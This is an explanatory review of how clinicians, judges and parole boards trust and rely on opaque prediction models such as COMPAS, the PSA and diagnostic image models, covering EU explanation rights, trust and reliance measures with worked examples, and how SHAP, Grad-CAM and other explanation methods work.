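# Human trust in opaque clinical and parole prediction models, and the effects of explanations

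## The models, the decisions and the demand for explanations

Statistical models now inform serious decisions about people in medicine and criminal justice. A physician reading a chest X-ray may see a model's diagnosis beside the image, such as an 80% probability of pneumonia, and must decide whether to treat the patient. A parole board considering a prisoner's release may have a forecast of whether that person will be arrested again. The physician and the board make the final decision and can disregard the model, but they often cannot see how it arrived at its output. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a "black box".

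The usual remedy is to accompany a prediction with an explanation, which is supposed to show why the model made that prediction. The explanation might be a coloured overlay on the X-ray or a list of the facts that raised a prisoner's score. Researchers have tested such explanations on clinicians, judges and lay volunteers to find out whether people who see them follow the model when it is right and reject its prediction when it is wrong.

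### Opacity through complexity and through secrecy

Some models are opaque because they are too complicated for anyone to follow. Deep neural networks, which are used to read medical images, compute their output through millions of interacting parameters, and Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, notes that even their developers cannot fully trace the process. Seeing the complete list of parameters would not help a radiologist understand the output. Random forests pose the same problem on a smaller scale. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, often hundreds, into one prediction. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the case that anyone can read, but nobody can keep several hundred trees in mind at once.

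Other models are opaque because their owners do not publish them. The standard example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores a person's chance of reoffending. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), provides only limited documentation. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a weighted sum of facts about the person. If that is right, a judge who had the weights could work out the score with a calculator. The company denies that it is secretive. In *Risk-assessment algorithms challenged in bail, sentencing and parole decisions*, its director of consulting told the ABA Journal, "There's no secret sauce to what we do."

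Publishing a secret model would end the secrecy immediately, but it would do little to make a deep network understandable. Explaining a deep network requires a separate method, which may misrepresent how the network works.

"Black box" therefore means different things in medicine and criminal justice. Most criminal justice instruments in use are simple scores from classical statistics. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, one of the most widely used in the world, dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working tool built with advanced machine learning, a random forest that advised Pennsylvania's parole board. Findings about judges mostly concern short lists of points, some public and some not, rather than models that nobody can read, such as those studied with heat maps on X-rays.

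Requiring transparency may also reduce accuracy more in medicine than in criminal justice. Ankolekar warns that demanding simpler medical models can make diagnoses less accurate. In criminal justice, the evidence that machine learning beats older methods is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi plausibly suggest that this is because complex methods gain most on images, sound and text, whereas a risk instrument uses a handful of facts such as age and criminal record. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a simple linear predictor. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conclude that transparency in this field matters more than the long dispute over which definition of fairness to apply, and that it is "readily obtainable", which is much harder to argue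 for a model that analyses X-rays.

### Three models

COMPAS draws on a 137-item questionnaire and the person's criminal record. Dressel and Farid described the tool as having 137 inputs, but equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items measure a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. A table from the R Street Institute (2023) lists the categories (criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, living situation) and notes that the company withholds the specifics as proprietary. *Pandora's Algorithmic Black Box* (2019) describes the output as a score from one to ten, with ten the highest risk. Northpointe's field guide (2011) describes two main risk models, one for reoffending in general and one for violent reoffending. Judges, parole boards and probation agencies see the scores but not the weights used to calculate them.

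The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is almost the reverse case. American courts use it after an arrest, when a judge must decide whether to release someone before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), describes how its researchers built the tool from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, and published the factors and the formula. There are nine factors:

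- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- any charge pending at the time of the offence
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- failures to appear in court in the past two years
- older failures to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

Staff in most places look these factors up in local databases. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that publishes guidance on the tool, explains how each factor's points count towards two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The points also determine whether the person is flagged for an elevated chance of arrest for a new violent offence. APPR's *How the PSA Works* advises courts to read the scores together with a locally written table of release conditions. Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), every report must show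 the person's result on all nine factors as well as the scores.

The PSA belongs in the comparison because it is not, strictly speaking, an opaque model. A judge can see everything in the formula but still has to decide when to follow it.

A diagnostic image model takes the pixels of a scan and outputs a finding with a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its prediction. Ankolekar describes a typical case in which the model flags a nodule on a lung scan and gives it an 87% probability of malignancy. The radiologist sees that number and a heat map, which marks the parts of the image that most affected the prediction. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist has no answer, because the heat map doesn't show what about the marked area led to the prediction.

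### How accurate the risk instruments are

How often a judge or parole board should follow a model depends on how good the model is. Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out to be correct, is a poor measure of this. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time, but it can't help a court distinguish people who are likely to reoffend from those who aren't.

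Researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a model that always scores the reoffender higher has an AUC of 1.

A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA. Given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the tools ranked the two in the wrong order roughly three times in ten. A separate review of nine instruments used in sentencing found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Including smaller studies widened the range to between 0.42, which is worse than chance, and 0.82.

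These tools are useful but weak, and a judge who always followed them would often be wrong. An AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. It does not measure calibration, which is whether people with a predicted risk of 10% really reoffend about 10% of the time, and few validation studies report this. It also does not determine where "high risk" begins. Whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high is a question of values, because lowering the threshold means detaining more people who would not have reoffended in order to release fewer who would.

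### Trust, reliance and the two ways to go wrong

Trust is an attitude, the person's belief that the model will help them, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, how far the model's output changes the person's decision, and researchers have several formulas for it. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a tired physician may follow a model they distrust because many patients are waiting.

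Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, or when it is worse than one's own judgement. Ankolekar cites a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI suggestions led radiologists of all experience levels toward the wrong diagnosis. In the best-known criminal justice case, a parole board denied a Mr. Rodríguez release on the basis of an erroneous COMPAS score. Rudin and colleagues describe the case, and *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to them, also discusses it.

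Under-reliance means rejecting the model when it is right, or when it is better than one's own judgement. A radiologist dismisses a correct mark on a small tumour and sends the patient home. A judge sees a low risk score, instinctively decides the defendant is unreliable, and jails someone who would have come back to court. Over-reliance and under-reliance both harm people's health or deprive them of liberty, and a measure that reduces one can easily increase the other. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

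Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It is narrower than over-reliance, which also includes following a wrong prediction when there is no other evidence. A physician who sees a clear lung but still diagnoses pneumonia because the model predicted it shows both.

It is also hard to tell when a risk score is wrong. If a person with a 30% risk reoffends, that does not prove the forecast was bad. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so some mistaken detentions are never discovered. In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the prediction was right. This difficulty is one reason why an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, cannot by itself count as under-reliance, since the override may have been correct.

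### Who asks for explanations

Clinicians want explanations because they have to judge whether to believe a particular prediction and explain the decision to the patient.

Defendants and prisoners, by contrast, want a way to challenge the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that people who do not know how a court's software profiled them cannot argue that it used the wrong facts. They value contestation because it corrects errors and because it treats the person with respect even when the outcome stays the same. One defendant, Eric Loomis, took his objection to COMPAS as far as Wisconsin's supreme court.

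European Union law partly supports such demands. The EU's Court of Justice has said that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", but Metikoš and van Domselaar note that this right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. It normally does not apply when a physician or judge signs the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

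The EU's AI Act goes further. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 86*, a person whom a decision significantly harms can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. This right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance, the list includes risk scores for criminal courts and tools that inform parole decisions. Diagnostic models normally count as high-risk under Annex I instead, as medical devices. Ankolekar reads the Act as giving patients a legal basis for explanations of AI-driven recommendations, but the wording of Article 86 probably excludes the patient with the lung nodule, although it covers the prisoner. The health uses that Annex III does cover are of a different kind. The European Commission describes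 one, a public system that decides who is eligible for a screening mammogram.

The European Commission's *Article 14* separately requires high-risk systems to enable their human overseers to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or override it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements will cover both hospitals and courts, but they do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

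The amendment did not change Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to the *Article 86* page of the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. So the right to an explanation already formally applies. It seems doubtful that the right will be much use before December 2027, because the postponed provisions include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is also unclear whether a simple points table counts as an "AI system" under the Act.

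An explanation that helps a defendant appeal may not help the judge who made the decision, and it may come only after the decision. Much of the case for explanations also assumes that people who see why a model made a prediction will trust the prediction only when it deserves trust. This requires an explanation that reflects what the model computed, that the reader understands, and that looks noticeably different when the prediction is wrong. Ankolekar cites research showing that explanations can sound plausible without matching the model's internal logic. Such an explanation could raise trust in good and bad predictions alike, which would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. If the assumption holds, people who see an explanation with the prediction should follow the model more often when it is right, and less often when it is wrong, than people who see the prediction alone.

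## How trust and reliance are measured

Trust questionnaires and records of people's decisions often give different results. The formulas for reliance can also conflict, so that an explanation looks helpful under one and harmful under another.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system". Researchers often reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve into one score.

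A single trust score treats distrust as the absence of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this assumption with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then rated the systems. A single score fitted their answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. If a physician finds a diagnostic model reliable but remains wary of it, averaging those answers gives the physician the same middling score as someone with no opinion.

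HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review, gives the scale 46% on a quality checklist, partly because its developers never defined trust and may never have tested the final statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. This bias matters less when researchers compare two groups that filled in the same form than when they treat an average of 5 as proof that people trust a model.

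Scores on the scale change when people are told how well a system performs. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had 270 Americans read a short story about an AI system. Average trust in a medical diagnosis app was 2.66 when the story described it performing badly and 4.66 when it performed well. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system, but nobody actually had to follow it. McGrath and colleagues validated a three-item version too, which researchers can repeat during a task without interrupting it much.

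A newer questionnaire by Körber has 19 items, including "The system reacts unpredictably" and "The system state was always clear to me" (HRI Scale Database, *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, 2025). According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such scales, the items form five groups: reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, and trust itself. Separate groups are useful for studying explanations, because an explanation may make people feel they understand a model without making them trust it more. But the understanding items measure only how well people think they understand the model, and people can be wrong about that.

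A high score on any of these scales is good only if the model is reliable. Researchers want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the model's reliability. A questionnaire score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody knows what rating out of 7 a model with 80% accuracy should receive.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried to compare trust with performance directly. They showed 418 British adults a model's predictions for 15 skin lesions, with a heat map and a score for each prediction's reliability. After each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Participants saw different sets of cases, and the model performed better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case trust ratings,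 but only 0.2% of the variation in a general trust questionnaire completed afterwards, so the questionnaire scores depended very little on how well the model had just performed. On the sliders, trust correlated at 0.93 with trustworthiness and at 0.87 with estimated accuracy, so participants seem to have treated the three questions as nearly the same one.

### Why trust scores cannot stand in for behaviour

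*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) shows that a trust questionnaire can miss an explanation's effect on reliance. In an online experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Half of them also saw the words that had most affected the prediction. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was practically the same in both groups, at 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighted words and 4.45 without them. But the group that saw the words corrected 39% of the errors that the model could have helped them correct, compared with 30% in the other group.

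Self-reports give some information about behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation of 0.425 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Researchers can better judge whether an explanation changes decisions by measuring behaviour, and can use questionnaires to help find out why.

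### Agreement and movement towards the model

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the model / all decisions

The main weakness of agreement as a measure of reliance is that people often agree with a model without being influenced by it. Suppose a radiologist and a model each call 90% of scans normal at random. They will agree on 82% of scans (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, and 35% of their estimates fell within the model's range before they had seen any of its output.

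Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found the same problem in four medical studies with 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the highest score on their index of the AI's influence was only 0.27. One of their remedies is to correct for chance:

corrected score = 1 − (1 − observed appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

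If people rely appropriately in 90% of cases and chance alone would produce 80%, the corrected score is 0.5, halfway from chance to perfection.

Another remedy is to record an answer before people see the model. Researchers can then calculate the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice:

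weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the model predicts 24 and the clinician settles on 23, the weight is 3/4, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the clinician kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's. A negative weight means they moved away from the model's estimate, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it.

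The formula divides by zero when the initial estimate and the advice are the same, and it becomes erratic when they are close. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the two differed by less than a week. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from clinicians who all move halfway towards the model's estimate, or from a group in which half ignore it and half copy it. Some researchers use a version with absolute values, which Campagner and colleagues list, but it counts moving two weeks away from the advice the same as moving two weeks towards it.

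Ben Green and Yiling Chen's influence score does not need an initial answer. It compares people who see the model with a separate group who do not. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, apply it to predictions about defendants:

influence = (aided person's prediction − unaided group's average) / (model's prediction − unaided group's average)

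If the unaided group estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending at 40% on average, the model predicts 70%, and an aided participant estimates 55%, the influence is 0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude cases where the model and the unaided average differ by less than five percentage points, for the same reason Nicolson and colleagues exclude near-ties.

This score is less reliable for individuals than it appears. The participant who said 55% might have said so without the model, and would still score 0.5. The score is informative only when averaged over many people who were randomly assigned to see the model or not.

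None of these measures takes account of whether the model was right. A person who copies every wrong prediction has a weight of advice of 1. Green and Chen therefore also measure the quality of predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the person reoffends and 0.49 if they do not, so lower is better. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a score on which higher is better, and from it they calculate the gain:

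gain = (aided people's score − unaided people's score) / (model's score − unaided people's score)

When the model predicts better than unaided people, a gain of 0.5 means that the aid closed half the gap between them, and a gain above 1 means that people with the aid did better than the model alone.

### Counting corrected and introduced errors

Schemmer and colleagues combine the initial answer with the truth. They set aside the cases where the person and the model agree from the start, since these cannot show whom the person relied on. The remaining cases give two rates:

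relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice / all own errors that met right advice

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept against wrong advice / all own right answers that met wrong advice

A low first rate means under-reliance, and a low second rate means over-reliance. In the hotel-review experiment, the explanation raised the first rate from 30% to 39%, while the second fell from 72% to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues treat the fall as no change because it was not statistically significant, but this is too generous. The uncertainty they report is consistent with a fall of about ten percentage points, which would cancel much of the benefit. They also chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, although its normal accuracy was 86%.

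Other researchers classify the same decisions differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used Schemmer's approach, and ten used an older one based only on the advice and the final decision. Suppose a person and a model independently make the same mistake, and the person sticks with it. The older approach counts this as over-reliance, although the advice didn't change the person's answer. Schemmer's approach excludes it. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

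The other two studies in the review tested whether the technology dominates the person. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes this approach, which uses odds ratios instead of percentages. One ratio covers cases where the person starts with the right answer and the model is wrong. It divides the odds that the person gives up the right answer because of the model by the odds that they keep it. A value above 1 means that people give up the right answer more often than they keep it.

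All these counts require predictions that are simply right or wrong. A fetal age estimate can be off by two days or by two months, and any cut-off between right and wrong would be arbitrary. Nicolson and colleagues instead ask who was closer to the truth at the start, the clinician or the model. They count a clinician as relying on the model if the final estimate is closer to the model's than the initial one was. This gives three classes:

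- **Appropriate reliance:** the clinician moved closer to a model that was more accurate, or did not move closer to one that was less accurate.
- **Under-reliance:** the clinician did not move closer to a model that was more accurate.
- **Over-reliance:** the clinician moved closer to a model that was less accurate.

The scheme judges the direction in which a clinician changes an estimate but ignores the size of the change and its result. Suppose the true age is 22 weeks, the clinician first says 20 and the model says 25. Because the model is further from the truth, a clinician who moves up to 22 has over-relied by this definition, despite reaching the correct answer. Two estimates that err in opposite directions can both be useful, but the scheme only considers whether the clinician should follow or ignore the model. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their classes do not show whether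 an estimate improved, so readers also need the average error.

### A worked example

These measures can give conflicting results, as in this invented example. A radiologist must say whether each of 100 scans shows cancer. The radiologist and the model are both right on 56 scans, only the model is right on 24, only the radiologist is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. Alone, the radiologist would be right on 70 scans and the model on 80.

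The radiologist now sees the model's predictions without explanations, and changes their mind only where a prediction differs from their own judgment. They accept 12 of the 24 useful corrections and resist 10 of the 14 errors, which gives a score of 56 + 12 + 10 = 78. With explanations, they accept 18 corrections but resist only 7 errors, which gives a score of 56 + 18 + 7 = 81.

Suppose the hospital then installs a worse model. The radiologist and the model are both right on 46 scans, only the model is right on 14, only the radiologist is right on 24, and neither is right on 16. The radiologist would still score 70 alone, but the model would score only 60. If the radiologist accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the explanations now lower the score.

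| Per 100 scans | Better model, no explanation | Better model, explanation | Worse model, no explanation | Worse model, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own errors corrected | 12 of 24 (50%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 10.5 of 14 (75%) |
| Own right answers kept | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 17.1 of 24 (71%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Agreement with the model | 78% | 87% | 76% | 84.5% |
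| Final accuracy | 78% | 81% | 70.1% | 68.5% |

With the better model, explanations increase over-reliance but still raise accuracy, because they lead to six extra corrections and only three extra mistakes. With the worse model, they lead to 3.5 extra corrections and about 5.1 extra mistakes, and the radiologist does worse than they would alone. At these rates, explanations improve accuracy only if the number of scans that only the model gets right is at least six-sevenths of the number that only the radiologist gets right. An experiment that reports only final accuracy may therefore mislead a hospital whose model or staff are better or worse than those in the experiment.

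Without explanations, the radiologist accepts 50% of the right advice and 29% of the wrong advice, a gap of 21 percentage points. With explanations, the figures are 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. The radiologist has become only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but much more willing to accept both.

The example also shows a problem with how Schemmer and colleagues define "appropriate reliance". They say that people achieve it when the person and the model together do better than either does alone. By that definition, the radiologist with explanations relies appropriately, since 81 is more than both 80 and 70, even though they give up half of their right answers that the model contradicts.

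In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that they affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the improvement as a sign that explanations helped people recognise good advice.

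Accuracy also counts every error equally. If the three extra mistakes were missed cancers and the six extra corrections each spared a patient an unnecessary biopsy, most patients would prefer the radiologist without explanations. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises researchers for confusing how people rely on a model with how good their decisions are. The safest practice is to report both rates as well as the final result.

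### The decision-theoretic benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, try to separate two reasons why people benefit less from a model than they could. People may follow it too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

Their method starts with the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model. It then compares the person's actual score with three others:

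- **The baseline** is the score from always following whichever is better on average, the model or the person.
- **The benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses the answer with the better expected result.
- **The constrained benchmark** is the best possible score for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the real person did, but in the best-chosen cases.

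The distance from the benchmark down to the actual score then splits into two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

In the example with the better model, the baseline is 80. If the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 94, because the radiologist and the model both get six scans wrong. Without explanations, the radiologist follows the model in 16 of 38 disagreements. Following it in 16 cases where it is right, and in no others, would give a score of 86. The radiologist therefore loses 8 scans by following the model too rarely and another 8 by following it in the wrong cases. Divided by the 14-point gap between baseline and benchmark, each loss is 0.57.

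With explanations, the radiologist follows the model in 25 disagreements, when the ideal is 24. The constrained benchmark rises to 93. Reliance loss falls to 1/14 (0.07), but discrimination loss rises to 12/14 (0.86). Changing how much the radiologist trusts the model overall could now improve the result by at most one scan. Further improvement requires information about which predictions are wrong.

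The radiologist has become slightly better at judging advice, as the gap between the two acceptance rates showed, even though their discrimination loss has risen. The loss rose because the constrained benchmark went up by seven scans while their score went up by three. Discrimination loss therefore depends partly on how often people follow the model, and researchers should not treat it as a pure measure of skill.

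Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but nearly all of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker combining their judgments would have done little better than the AI alone. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether explanations can help people and an AI together outperform the AI.

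The framework also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a radiologist cannot make out a scan, guesses "no cancer", and defers to a model that is right 95% of the time on such scans. If the guess was correct and the model wrong, deferring counts as over-reliance in Schemmer's rates. Guo and colleagues would count it as the right choice, because they judge it by what the radiologist could have known. This standard seems fairer, especially for forecasts of reoffending, where even the best possible model would often be wrong about individuals.

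It is also harder to apply, because the benchmark requires an estimate of how likely the person and the model each are to be right in a given case, and most cases are unique. Guo and colleagues obtain an upper limit by treating every known outcome as if the decision-maker could have foreseen it, as the calculation above does, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. The upper limit is probably far too high for reoffending, which depends partly on chance. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not cover a physician who chooses an answer in between.

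### Missing first answers, disputed truth and unseen outcomes

The more informative measures need data that hospitals and courts often lack. Most use an answer the person gave before seeing the model's output, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies collected one. In practice, a clinician may see the model's output together with the scan, and a judge may read the risk score before forming a view. Without an initial answer, researchers can't tell whether the output led the person to correct an error or the person would have given the same answer anyway.

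Asking people for their own prediction before showing them the model's can change their behaviour. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the model's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Results from such two-step experiments may therefore not apply to workplaces where people see the model's output first.

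Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two competent physicians may choose different treatments for the same patient, and either treatment may work. Researchers sometimes treat the majority view of an expert panel as the correct answer, but this scores clinicians and models as wrong when they detect something the panel missed.

Court records also cannot show whether detained defendants would have been arrested again if released. Suppose 100 defendants receive low risk scores, and the judge releases 70 and detains 30. Of the 70 released, 7 are arrested again, a rate of 10%. If the other 30 were equally risky, 27 of the detentions prevented no arrests. But the judge may have noticed warning signs that the model did not include, and half of the 30 might have been arrested again. The records are consistent with both possibilities, so they cannot show whether the 30 overrides were under-reliance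 or good judgement.

Leaving out the detained people removes every case in which the judge overrode a low score, so it does not solve the problem. Researchers can still calculate agreement for all 100 defendants, and influence too if they have a comparable group of decisions made without the score. To calculate Schemmer's rates, Nicolson's classes or Guo's losses, they have to make assumptions about the people in jail. Experiments with past defendants avoid missing outcomes by using only cases where the outcome is known, but a court released the person in each of those cases, and they may differ from the cases a judge finds hardest.

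## What explanations compute, and why they might help or mislead

Most explanations of opaque models are post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces them after the model has made its prediction. The procedure uses only the model and the case. Nobody yet knows whether the patient has cancer or the prisoner will reoffend, so the procedure can only describe how the model reached its prediction.

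### Feature attribution

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each input a share of the prediction. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

Suppose an invented risk score uses age and prior convictions, and its average prediction across all defendants is 0.40. For one defendant, it predicts 0.50 from age alone, 0.60 from prior convictions alone, and 0.80 from both. The amount age adds depends on the order in which the inputs enter. Age adds 0.10 if it enters first (from 0.40 to 0.50) and 0.20 if it enters second (from 0.60 to 0.80). SHAP averages the two, so age gets 0.15. Prior convictions add 0.20 if they enter first and 0.30 if they enter second, so they get 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.40, the difference between the average prediction and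 this defendant's prediction.

With more inputs, the average covers every possible order:

share of input i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

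The number of possible sets grows from 512 for nine inputs to more than 10^41 for 137, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of sets. A weighted sum needs no sampling. If its inputs are independent, each share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. A judge with a published points table could therefore use subtraction to work out most of what SHAP would show.

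v(S) is hard to calculate because most models cannot run with inputs missing. The software has to fill the gaps, and two methods are common. The first draws the missing values from everybody in the data, which can create people who do not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 convictions. The second draws them only from people who resemble the defendant on the known inputs, which can credit an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model reads only prior convictions and predicts 0.60 for a defendant, against a baseline of 0.40. People of the defendant's age tend to have more convictions than average, so age alone implies a prediction of 0.50. The second method gives age a share of 0.05, the average of the 0.10 it adds on its own and the 0 it adds once convictions are known. The explanation would list age as having raised the defendant's score, although deleting age from the file would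 not change the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, recommends that researchers acknowledge both the problem of correlated inputs and the ambiguity in how they define v(S).

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM, the most common heat-map method in the medical studies, works in four steps:

1. The network's last convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each has high values wherever the layer detects a certain pattern, such as a bright round patch.
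2. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the diagnosis score for every cell, which is how much the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each feature map to give the map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image.

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and their values in one cell are 0.9 and 0.4. The cell's total is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37, so it appears fairly warm. If the second map were much stronger there, the total would be negative and the cell would be blank. The heatmap therefore hides regions that counted against the diagnosis. It is also coarse. In the mammograms that *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) analysed, each Grad-CAM cell covered about 6 mm of breast, too much to pick out a single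 speck of calcium.

### Similar cases, counterfactuals and written reasons

Some explanations show the physician similar past images with their confirmed diagnoses. To find them, software takes the list of numbers that a network computes for the new image shortly before its prediction, and searches an archive for the images with the closest lists. Which images count as similar therefore depends on the network, and two scans may have close lists because the same machine took them.

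A prototype model makes a prediction by comparing a new image with typical image patches it learned during training, such as the spiky edge of a malignant mass. It scores how strongly some part of the image resembles each patch and adds up the weighted scores. The comparisons shown to the radiologist are therefore the ones that produced the prediction. But a deep network computes the resemblance, so the radiologist may not see why two patches count as alike.

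A counterfactual explanation is the input nearest to the original that would give a different output. If the threshold for "high risk" is 0.70, a defendant who scored 0.80 might have scored 0.68 with two prior convictions instead of four. Being twelve years older might also have brought the score below the threshold. Which of these changes is "nearest" depends on how many years of age the designer treats as equal to one conviction. Neither shows how the defendant could reduce their actual risk, since deleting a conviction from the record would lower the score without changing the person.

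A language model can write reasons for its own answer or for another model's prediction. It generates the text word by word, based on which words are likely given the case and the answer. This process doesn't require the reasons to match whatever produced the answer, and the model can write plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

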